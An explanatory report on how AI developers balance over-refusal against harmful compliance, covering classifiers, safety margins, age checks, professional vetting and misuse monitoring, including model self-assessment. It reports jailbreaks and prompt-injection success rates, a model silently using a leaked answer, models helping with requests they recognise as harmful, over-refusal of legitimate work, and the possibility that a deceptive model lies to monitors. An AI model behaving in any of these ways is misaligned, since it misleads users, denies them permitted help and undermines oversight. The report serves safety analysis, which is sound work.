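Adding instructions doesn't always improve a model's behavior. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved appropriately throughout 93% of long conversations about elections with no system prompt, but 87% on claude.ai, which uses one. A deployer should test the model with the exact system prompt its users will get.

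### The same model as tutor and as answer machine

An experiment with nearly a thousand high school pupils in Turkey shows how much the set-up can matter. Bastani and colleagues ran it in 2023 using GPT-4, then a frontier model, and published it in *PNAS* in 2025.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* describes a field experiment in maths classes across three grades. Some pupils practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A third group had only traditional resources such as textbooks, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication. All three groups later took an exam without AI.

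| Group | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Exam result, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | Most of the loss avoided |

The practice figures come from KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. They are relative, so if pupils without AI had solved 40 of 100 problems, those with GPT Base would have solved about 59 and those with GPT Tutor about 91. A school that looked only at homework would have thought both chatbots helped.

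Pupils with GPT Base often copied its answers, including wrong ones, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. They also misjudged how much they had learned, so asking them whether the chatbot helped would not have revealed the problem. GPT Tutor made pupils work through the problems themselves, which prevented most of the harm. It greatly improved their practice results but did not clearly improve their exam results.

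The experiment can't show which part of GPT Tutor mattered most. The teachers' input may have made its help more accurate, and the hints may have made pupils think. A school could separate the two effects by testing a version that has the teachers' material but gives full answers. Teachers also had to spend time preparing that material, and would have to do so again for each new set of lessons.

A test of dangerous requests would not detect any of this harm, because asking for the answer to an equation is not dangerous. A general chatbot that refuses such a request is over-refusing, but in a maths lesson, giving the answer may be a worse mistake than refusing. The developer of a general model can't know which situation applies, so the school or the company that builds the tutor has to decide.

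### Trading one error for the other

The two errors, refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones, are linked. In a simplified picture, a model scores each request by how likely it is to be harmful and refuses any that score above a threshold. If the developer lowers the threshold, the model refuses more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. If the developer raises it, the model refuses fewer of both. To reduce both errors at once, the developer has to make the scores more accurate.

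Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic found that it also refused acceptable requests more often. By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, of the models compared, it helped with permitted security work most often and refused malicious requests least often.

Developers sometimes choose to accept more over-refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 is very good at hacking, so Anthropic set the classifiers around it to leave a wide safety margin. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says the classifiers will block some harmless work while the company tries to make them more accurate.

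### How Claude Haiku 5.5 handles sensitive requests

Claude Haiku 5.5, released by Anthropic in October 2026, improved on both errors. It was well below the frontier at release and far behind Claude Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own capability index. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 99.71% of its replies to harmful requests, on subjects such as weapons, surveillance, child safety and elections, were harmless. The model had a near-final version of the claude.ai system prompt when it received these requests.

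Haiku 5.5 wrongly refused 0.82% of harmless requests on these subjects, compared with 3.05% for Haiku 4.5, released a year earlier. These rates don't apply to ordinary requests, most of which have nothing to do with weapons or self-harm.

The right balance between wrongful refusals and harmful replies depends on who is asking and how much harm the replies could do. Suppose a service gets a million requests on sensitive subjects and 1% of them are harmful. At these rates, Haiku 5.5 would wrongly refuse about 8,100 people and give a harmful reply to 29. If the 29 replies were mostly rude jokes, the developer should probably make the model more permissive. If one of them gave real help with a weapon, preventing it would be worth annoying 8,100 users. A single percentage can't settle this, because it counts a rude joke and help with a weapon as one error each.

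A persistent abuser can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 0.29% chance of success, someone making 100 attempts would have about a 25% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since people can use each refusal to work out what to change. But the tests left out Anthropic's monitoring and other protections, which might catch someone making that many attempts.

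Haiku 5.5 did less well as an agent. Anthropic gave it 61 malicious coding requests, including requests to write malware, ten times each. It refused 84.3% of the 610 attempts, compared with 66.6% for Haiku 4.5. It complied with roughly 96 others, although it may not have produced anything that worked. It helped with 98.9% of permitted security requests, up from 88.7% for Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic reports several weaknesses:

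- Haiku 5.5 still has problems in some sensitive conversations, including those about self-harm and eating disorders. Anthropic advises businesses that use the API to add their own safeguards.
- In long conversations about weapons, it did worse than Haiku 4.5 when it had no system prompt.
- It can follow instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or email (prompt injection). On one benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 7.1% of the time, down from 83.2% for Haiku 4.5 but still well above the 1.0% for Opus 5.5. When Haiku 5.5 was operating a computer through its screen, they succeeded 24.4% of the time.
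- It makes up facts about as often as Haiku 4.5, and more often than the larger current Claude models.
- In one test, it used a leaked answer without telling the user in 17% of cases, compared with 2% for Haiku 4.5.

The last two come from a summary of Anthropic's system card by the consultant Alex Januschewsky. He also notes that, despite the fall in over-refusals, Haiku 5.5 turned down harmless requests more often than any other model tested in Anthropic's automated behaviour audit. The 0.82% comes from single questions, whereas such audits usually simulate longer and more varied tasks. The audit is therefore more relevant to a business that wants an assistant for long jobs, while the 0.82% is more useful to one that answers short questions.

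### Matching cyber safeguards to ability

Haiku 5.5 is much weaker at hacking than the larger models from the same family. On a test of multi-stage cyber operations, Opus 5.5 completed 67.6% of the challenges and Sonnet 5.5 completed 46.1%, but a pre-release version of Haiku 5.5 completed only 3.3%. In another test, which used known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, Haiku 5.5 ran code of its own choosing in 4 of 410 attempts. Anthropic switched off the cyber safeguards for these tests, so the results measure what the models can do rather than what a customer can get from them.

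Anthropic gave Haiku 5.5 stricter cyber safeguards than Haiku 4.5, which was worse at hacking, and lighter ones than its other recent models. Pogorelec reports that Haiku 5.5's safeguards allow more kinds of defensive work than Sonnet 5.5's. They still block penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to attack its systems to find weaknesses. Security professionals can apply for fewer restrictions. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved* that Sonnet 5.5, released nine days before Haiku 5.5, was the first Sonnet model with cyber safeguards.

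Lighter safeguards make sense for Haiku 5.5 because an attacker needs a model that is both willing and able to help. Haiku 5.5 failed to refuse 15.7% of malicious coding requests and completed 3.3% of the cyber challenges. Multiplying these rates gives a rough combined figure of 0.5%. For Opus 5.5, the rates are 19.0% and 67.6%, which gives about 13%, or 25 times as much. The two tests used different tasks, so these products aren't real success rates. But they show why models with similar refusal rates can pose very different risks, and why Opus 5.5 needs stronger safeguards.

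Anthropic got the 98.9% figure for permitted security requests by testing the model alone, without the safeguards that surround it in ordinary use. The requests included testing a website for weaknesses. The safeguards may block some of the same work, so a security tester could meet more refusals in ordinary use than in the test.

Anthropic did not relax its protections against biological and chemical weapons in the same way. It treats Haiku 5.5 as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known weapon of this kind. Haiku 5.5 therefore has the same protections as Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, whereas Haiku 4.5 had lighter ones a year before. Because Haiku 5.5 is not at the frontier, Anthropic assessed this risk using only automated tests, without the human expert trials it runs on stronger models.

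### Whether smaller models judge borderline requests worse

Small models seem likely to handle borderline requests badly. They may not know enough chemistry to recognise that an ordinary-sounding question is dangerous, or attend closely enough to context to recognise that a violent request comes from a novelist. As a result, they might refuse too much, too little or both.

Anthropic gave the same agent tests to models of different sizes, which allows a partial check. The two Haiku models in the table are the small ones.

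| Model | Malicious coding requests refused | Harmful computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 66.6% | 58.9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 82.6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 88.5% | 87.5% |

Size made little difference among the 2026 models. Haiku 5.5 refused more malicious requests than Opus 5.5 in both tests, though the three-point gap in coding is only about two of the 61 requests and could easily be chance. The improvement from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 is much larger than any gap between the newer models, so a year of better training seems to have mattered more than size.

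One measure of a model's judgement is the share of malicious requests it refuses minus the share of permitted requests it fails to help with. This is better than the refusal rate alone, since a model could refuse 100% of malicious requests by refusing everything. A model that refused at random would score about 0, and a perfect one would score 100. Haiku 4.5 scores 55 and Haiku 5.5 scores 83. Opus 5.5 could score at most 81, even if it helped with every permitted request. On this test, then, Haiku 5.5 told the two kinds of request apart about as well as the larger Opus 5.5.

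Older results on over-refusal don't fit the claim either. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports that in 2025 Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the most capable models, refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, while the smaller Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05%. Both rates are low, but Opus 4.5 was more than four times as likely to refuse. Its mistaken refusals were mainly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Greater knowledge of these subjects may make a model more likely to treat a question as dangerous.

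All of these figures come from one company's tests of its own models. The terrorism test published in July 2026 provides a little outside evidence. Falcon3, whose largest model has only 10 billion parameters, was among the safest models in that test. But the test did not measure over-refusal, so Falcon3 may simply refuse a lot.

The claim that smaller models judge worse has more support when the model has to follow a situation over many steps. Haiku 5.5 had the most over-refusals in the automated audit, and it is easier to fool with hidden instructions than Opus 5.5 is. But it behaved appropriately throughout 99% of the long election conversations through the API, the best result of any recent model Anthropic tested. The evidence so far doesn't support the claim as a general rule, but long tasks deserve extra testing before a business gives them to a small model.

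A business can do some of this testing itself. It could write 100 awkward but harmless requests that its customers might make and 100 that the model should refuse, then run each ten times with its own system prompt. At 1,000 tokens read and 500 written per request, the 2,000 runs would cost about 70 cents with Haiku 5.5, far less than paying someone to read the replies. The result would still be rough, because even a model that answered all 100 harmless requests could be wrongly refusing up to about 3% of such requests, roughly the rate Anthropic measured for Haiku 4.5.

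## Filtering requests and checking who the user is

However well a developer trains a model, it will sometimes comply with a harmful request. Many developers therefore run classifiers alongside their hosted models. These block some of the harmful requests that the model would have answered, but they also block some harmless ones. A classifier can't distinguish a criminal asking how to break into a network from someone the network's owner has hired to test it, so some developers also check who the user is.

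### How a classifier works

A classifier gives each request a score, and the system acts on anything above the developer's threshold. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, these rules mean that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most strictly.

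A dangerous reply can look harmless to a program that checks it without the user's request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that checks the request first, then checks the request and reply together as the model writes. If the score crosses a threshold partway through, the user doesn't get the rest of the reply. The researchers ran their classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and set the threshold so that the classifiers would refuse 0.1% of those conversations.

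When a classifier flags a request, the developer can block it, warn the user or pass it to a weaker model. Anthropic usually passes it to a weaker model. With Claude Fable 5, it at first sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user. Anthropic explains that users of Claude Opus 5.5 can turn off automatic switching. The conversation then pauses, and they can reword the message or choose another model. Anthropic blocks some requests, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning, without offering another model. A less capable model can be part of the safeguards around a stronger one because it can answer most harmless questions well enough and gives an attacker less help.

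Anthropic initially hid some of Fable 5's safeguards from users. In a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company apologised and called this "the wrong tradeoff". It had hidden them because it could aim hidden safeguards more narrowly, with very few false positives. Anthropic said it would have to block more harmless requests until its classifiers improved, because visible safeguards are easier to work around.

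Anthropic also charges users for some requests that its classifiers block before the model replies, including those blocked by its biology classifiers. It does this to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive, but a student whose harmless biology question is blocked may also have to pay.

### Why rare harm is hard to filter

Suppose a service gets a million requests, of which 100 are harmful and 999,900 are harmless. A classifier that catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly stops 1% of the harmless ones would stop 90 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the requests it stops would be harmful, even though it classifies about 99% of all requests correctly.

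The service blocks 111 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. This is clearly worthwhile when the harmful request is for help with a biological weapon, but not when it is for a rude poem.

A second check can greatly improve the result. Suppose the service sends everything the first classifier flags to a slower, more careful one, which also catches 90% of the harmful requests it sees and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The service can then make the first classifier more sensitive, because it no longer refuses every request that classifier flags. In the last row of the table, the first classifier catches 99% of harmful requests but flags 5% of harmless ones.

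| Set-up | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 90 | 9,999 |
| The same classifier, then a careful check | 81 | 100 |
| A more sensitive classifier, then a careful check | 89 | 500 |

The last set-up blocks almost as many harmful requests as a single classifier does, but only about a twentieth as many harmless ones. The careful check runs on only 5% of the traffic, so it can use a fairly large amount of compute on each request.

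These figures assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both wrongly flag the same harmless question about viruses, the second check will clear fewer of the users the first one wrongly flagged. It therefore helps if the two work in different ways.

### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured the effects of Anthropic's original system, which used separate classifiers for requests and replies. The system reduced the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to bypass the safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%, but it added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations.

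The 2026 system uses two stages. First, a linear probe screens every exchange by applying a simple formula to the model's internal numbers. The model already computes these numbers to do its work, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma would need about 377,000 operations per token, while running a 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion. When the probe's score is high, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 also checks the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The researchers found that the probe and the classifier had less similar mistakes than two ordinary classifiers did, so the combination did better than either alone.

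The paper compares the new system with a version of the older design and two intermediate ones.

| System | Computation (older design = 100) | Share of traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks found per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads request and reply together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
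| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Anthropic says that using the new system to guard Claude Opus 4 would add about 1% to the computation. That fits the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is 0.8%.

The refusal figure comes from December 2025, when the researchers ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic without letting it block anything. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, or 55,000 requests in a million, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%, or 500 in a million. Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper counts all refused queries, so some of those 500 may have been harmful.

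Anthropic also says that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. But the 0.38% came from a much smaller sample and an earlier version of the classifiers. In the newer paper's own comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The reduction in computation is much larger and less open to doubt.

The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker than it looks in the table. Testers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts against the final system, and two in 226,000 attempts against the single classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. Chance could easily explain that difference. In more than 1,700 hours of trying, nobody found a method that worked on all the test questions for the final system.

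### When a cheap model can do without a filter

If a filter costs the same to run for every model, it adds proportionally much more to the price of using a cheap one. A thousand requests, each with 1,000 tokens read and 500 written, cost $14 with Claude Opus 5.5 and 35 cents with Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Pogorelec, Haiku 5.5's prices for short prompts are 90% below Haiku 4.5's, so using Haiku 4.5 as a filter to read all these requests and replies would cost about $1.50. That is about 11% of the cost of the requests with Opus 5.5, but more than four times their cost with Haiku 5.5.

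If a classifier the size of Haiku 4.5 checked everything at that price, it would add 11% to the cost of using Opus 5.5 but would cost more than four times as much as using Haiku 5.5. If it checked only the 5.5% that a probe passed on, it would cost about 8 cents, which is 0.6% of the Opus bill and 24% of the Haiku bill. These are list prices, and a developer pays less to run its own models, but checking would still add a much larger percentage to the cost of Haiku than to the cost of Opus.

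A developer can cut this cost by building the classifier from a cheaper model. With Haiku 5.5 in place of Haiku 4.5, checking 5.5% of the traffic would cost less than a cent. Probes also cost less when the model they guard is smaller. But a probe needs access to the model's internal numbers, so a start-up can't build one for a closed model it uses through an API, though it could if it ran an open-weight model itself.

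Staff costs for safeguards don't fall when the model is smaller. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5. Few small developers could do anything similar, though they can use classifiers that others have published.

Sometimes a developer can reasonably leave a filter out, most clearly when the model is too weak to give real help with the harm the filter covers. Claude Sonnet 5 was much worse at hacking than Claude Mythos 5, so Anthropic gave it lighter cyber safeguards, similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8, rather than none. A product that allows little free text, such as an accounting tool that reads invoices and returns totals, may not need a weapons filter either.

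Developers have to make this argument separately for each kind of harm. A model that can't find a flaw in a web browser can still give a terrible reply to somebody who is suicidal, so a small companion model may need no filter for hacking but a very good one for self-harm. The developer also has to revisit the argument whenever it updates the model, which is why Haiku 5.5 got stricter cyber safeguards than its weaker predecessor.

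### Choosing a safety margin

A developer worried about missing harmful requests can set the classifier's threshold so low that it also blocks requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these extra blocked requests a safety margin. On Fable 5, for example, Anthropic aimed to block ransomware and penetration testing and to allow debugging and routine security fixes. To be safe, it also blocked a large fraction of the low-risk work in between, such as scanning public systems.

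A wide margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks. If a jailbreak gets a request just past the threshold, answering that request would probably do little harm. An attacker needs a much better jailbreak to get dangerous help.

In a June 2026 case, researchers at Amazon used a jailbreak to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code exploiting one of them. When the US government learned of this, it put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone for more than two weeks. In Anthropic's own tests, every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. On that evidence, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic still trained another classifier, which stops the technique more than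 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests.

A developer can widen a classifier's safety margin without changing its rules, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 5.5. The earlier Opus 5 was worse at writing exploits than Mythos 5, and SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expected its classifiers to step in about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, was at the frontier, and Anthropic found that it matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every hacking test the company reported. Its safeguards enforce the same policy as those on Opus 5, but Anthropic chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" while it works on false positives. A programmer who moved from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 could therefore find that the classifier blocks more harmless work.

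Developers can narrow the margin after launch. Fable 5's classifiers initially blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic then rewrote the rules with expert advice, described the harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but the announcement doesn't report how many it misses. Lowering the threshold for what counts as harmless could also produce an 85% fall.

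Users complained about the false positives. In its defence, Anthropic estimates that waiting for better biology classifiers would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, including the many people who never ask about biology. This is a fair argument for a short period, but it gets weaker the longer the wide margin stays in place, and it doesn't help a virologist whose ordinary work remains blocked.

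### Guessing how old users are

The right reply to a request can depend on the user's age, and children can lie about theirs. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT worldwide in January 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is launching age prediction for ChatGPT accounts*. The system estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as general conversation topics, the times of day the account is used and how long it has existed. It can override the date of birth the user gave and change its estimate later.

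According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a user whom the system classifies as a teenager can keep using ChatGPT but may see less content that shows graphic violence or promotes unhealthy dieting, and less sexual, romantic or violent role-play. An adult can appeal through Persona, an outside company, by taking a live selfie or uploading a government ID, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate but never the images, and stops predicting the user's age after the check.

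OpenAI says the system "is not perfect" but gives no error rates on this page. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of a million accounts belong to minors, and that the system recognises 80% of minors but mistakes 3% of adults for minors. It would put 80,000 minors and 27,000 adults in the teenage group, and miss 20,000 minors. To miss only 5,000, OpenAI might have to misjudge 10% of adults, or 90,000 people. False positives are a smaller problem here than in screening for weapons requests, because teenagers are much more common among users than would-be terrorists are.

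TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were wrongly placed in the teenage version and resent handing over more personal details to get out of it. Complaints are a poor guide to which error is more common, because an adult who can't get a violent scene written for a novel will notice, whereas a 15-year-old whom ChatGPT treats as an adult has no reason to report it. To find out how many minors are treated as adults, OpenAI would need a group of users whose ages it knows from another source.

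The privacy objection applies even when the system guesses a user's age correctly, because it has to analyse how everyone uses ChatGPT. Users can avoid this only by showing Persona a face or an ID, if the check is available for their account. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*, OpenAI called the policy "a privacy compromise for adults" but "a worthy tradeoff". It also argues that knowing who is a minor lets it give adults more freedom. Without any estimate of age, it would have to apply the teenage rules to everyone or the adult rules to children. Character.AI faces the same problem in enforcing its ban on open-ended chats for minors.

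Parental controls rely on families instead of predictions. A parent who links their account to a teenager's can set quiet hours, control features such as memory, and get an alert if ChatGPT detects signs of acute distress, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT’s New Age Detection System Includes ‘Selfie’ Verification*. Parents can't read the conversations, which protects teenagers who want to ask about something private but means parents learn of a problem only if the teenager mentions it or the system detects it. The controls don't help teenagers whose parents never set them up, and some of those teenagers may need help most.

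### Verifying professionals

A penetration tester and an attacker can send a model identical requests. The difference lies in who is asking and whether the system's owner has agreed, so better classifiers can't distinguish the two.

Verification lets a developer identify users whose requests are less likely to be malicious. Suppose 1 in 10 requests from the public to write exploit code is malicious, but only 1 in 10,000 from professionals whose identity and employer the developer has checked. Answering 10,000 of these requests would help attackers 1,000 times if they came from the public, but only once if they came from the professionals. The developer can then use looser filters for the professionals without loosening them for everyone.

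Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels of access since October 2026.

| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Most users allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently slower |
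| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number, and have to meet security requirements because an approved account is worth stealing. From 15 December 2026, even the Defense level will require phishing-resistant logins and will no longer allow long-lived API keys. Some uses remain forbidden at every level, including extortion and mass destruction of data. Anthropic warns that its filters may still block permitted work by approved users.

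The programme shuts out some people with good reasons to use it. An independent researcher can get only Defense access, which doesn't cover penetration testing. A small testing firm without recognised credentials must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show evidence of recent client work, so a new firm can't qualify however good its staff are. People on Claude's free plan can't apply at all. Anthropic points out that ordinary secure programming doesn't require approval. Applicants can try again after seven days, and an organisation that qualifies for a lower level gets it while waiting for a decision on a higher one. These rules help, but some capable researchers will still have to use other models.

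Data retention also raises a privacy concern, because security work often involves clients' secrets and Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data to watch for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for its strongest models can avoid this requirement for internal work, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

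Biologists have had to wait longer. In August 2026, Anthropic said that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology or drug development, because the model passed questions on subjects such as virology and toxicology to Opus 5. The company has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals looser biology safeguards on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

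Vetting users may not be worthwhile for weaker models. Anthropic's page on the cyber programme lists Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but not Haiku, although Pogorelec reports that professionals can apply for fewer restrictions on Haiku 5.5 too. If a model can do little damage even when misused, the developer can loosen the filter for everyone, which costs less than vetting and doesn't require users to prove their identity.

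### Running a model without these checks

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out classifiers, age checks and vetting. A company that hosts the model can add them for its own customers, but those customers can switch to a host that doesn't. A business that offers a downloaded model to the public therefore has to provide its own protections, such as the classifiers OpenAI built from gpt-oss.

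This limits what a filter on a hosted sub-frontier model can achieve. A skilled attacker it blocks may lose only the time it takes to set up an equally good open-weight model. A security researcher it wrongly blocks may switch as well, and the developer can then no longer monitor either of them. The filter does more for people who aren't trying to get round it. Most teenagers who talk to a chatbot will use whatever app is already on their phone, and few will download model weights because the app declined a role-play.

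## Monitoring, correcting and withdrawing a model in use

A filter mostly checks one conversation at a time, but some misuse shows up only across many. For example, 100,000 friendly messages to strangers on a dating app are probably a scam if they all come from one account, even though each would be harmless alone. Other problems appear only after release because nobody thought to test for them. A developer that hosts its model can look for both in its usage records, and can then change the model or withdraw it.

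### What a developer can learn from use

Conversations with chatbots are often private, and there are far too many for staff to read. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic studies them in bulk:

1. A model summarises each conversation, for example by topic, and leaves out personal details.
2. A program groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations.
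3. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without personal details.
4. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals something private.

When researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, it put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. They also checked its results for 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final groups. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so even a small company could afford it.

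Clio can reveal problems that nobody was looking for. It uncovered a network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines, and Anthropic banned them. But Clio discards small groups to protect privacy, which also hides a person who acts alone.

The privacy protection has no mathematical guarantee either. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone could extract private information from summaries like these. The minimum group size is one possible weak point. A person with many accounts could write fake conversations resembling another user's real one until the group containing them was large enough to keep.

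Users also report problems, often quickly. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes how asking "What is protein?" made Claude Fable 5 switch to a weaker model. Complaints also led Anthropic to reveal a hidden safeguard within days. But people mainly report what annoys them, so few complain about a chatbot that agrees with them, and people who use one to commit fraud don't report that it helped.

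Developers investigate accounts to find deliberate abuse. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a mix of automated detection and human review. An investigator who starts from one suspicious conversation can check what else the account did and whether other accounts behave the same way. The developer can then ban the account or, in some cases, switch off only the tool it misused. Publishing the findings in a threat report helps other companies look for the same signs, although it also shows abusers how the developer caught them.

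### Asking the model to assess its own conversations

In October 2026 Anthropic described a cheap way to check every conversation for misuse. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction, hidden from the user, after each of Claude's replies. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence reason.

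When Claude assesses a conversation, it has already processed the text, whereas a separate monitor would have to read it all again. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the assessment takes about ten tokens and adds less than 2% to the computation.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false-positive rate. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which also makes mistakes. If that classifier caught 90% of harmful conversations, self-assessment would catch about 70% of them (78% of 90%), plus any it caught that the classifier missed.

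Even a 1% false-positive rate produces far more false alarms than people can read. Anthropic therefore groups the flags by customer each night and sends accounts with several serious flags to its safety staff. If mistakes are independent, someone who has ten harmless conversations in a day has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of getting three or more flags, while someone who has ten harmful ones is almost certain to get that many. But a business with 10,000 harmless conversations a day would get about 100 false flags, so the number of flags means little unless Anthropic also considers how much the customer uses Claude.

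Self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. According to 凤凰网, self-assessment caught more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September it led Anthropic to a group using Claude to automate romance scams. It can also recognise kinds of harm missing from its training. When the researchers left all examples of fraud out of the training data, it still caught at least 80% of fraud cases.

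Self-assessment works much less well as a live filter. In Anthropic's tests, using it to block conversations reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see which messages were blocked and reword them. When Claude makes the assessment silently, attackers don't learn which messages it flagged, but they have already received the reply.

O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that self-assessment relies on the model that produced a harmful answer to report it. A prompt that tricks the model into helping may also trick it into judging the conversation harmless, whereas a separate monitor might not be fooled. The evidence on this is mixed. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the harmful questions that it correctly identified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more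 than half. A model can therefore recognise harm and help anyway, and self-assessment can catch such cases. But recognising an openly harmful question is easier than recognising a clever deception while taking part in the conversation.

Self-assessment also inherits the blind spots of Claude Mythos Preview, the stronger model that wrote its training examples. A future model that deliberately deceived its users could also lie in its assessments. O'Shei recommends keeping outside controls that the model can't override by persuasion, which seems right for any serious harm.

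### Whether a small model needs a stronger monitor

Models get better at assessing themselves as they become more capable. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic compared four models of different sizes and found that, at a 1% false-positive rate, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest caught 96%. A developer that relied on a small model's self-assessment would miss most harmful conversations.

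A weak monitor can still find people who misuse a model heavily. If it flags 16% of harmful conversations, someone who has 100 of them a day would get about 16 flags, compared with one for a harmless user with as many conversations. Someone with ten harmful conversations would have only about a 20% chance of getting at least three flags. These estimates again assume that the monitor's mistakes are independent, but a monitor that misses one scam message may well miss a thousand similar ones.

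Having Claude Opus 5.5 reread a thousand conversations of 1,500 tokens each would cost at least $6 at list prices, about 17 times what the conversations themselves cost with Claude Haiku 5.5. As with filters, it makes more sense to use the strong model only on what a cheaper check flags, plus a small random sample of the rest. The random sample is important because it can reveal problems the cheaper check missed.

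A model below the frontier can do the monitoring. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-sized model, to search those chats after discovering that the filters had been off. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate safety tests and 62 from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. They would have missed any dangerous conversation that Sonnet 5 did not flag.

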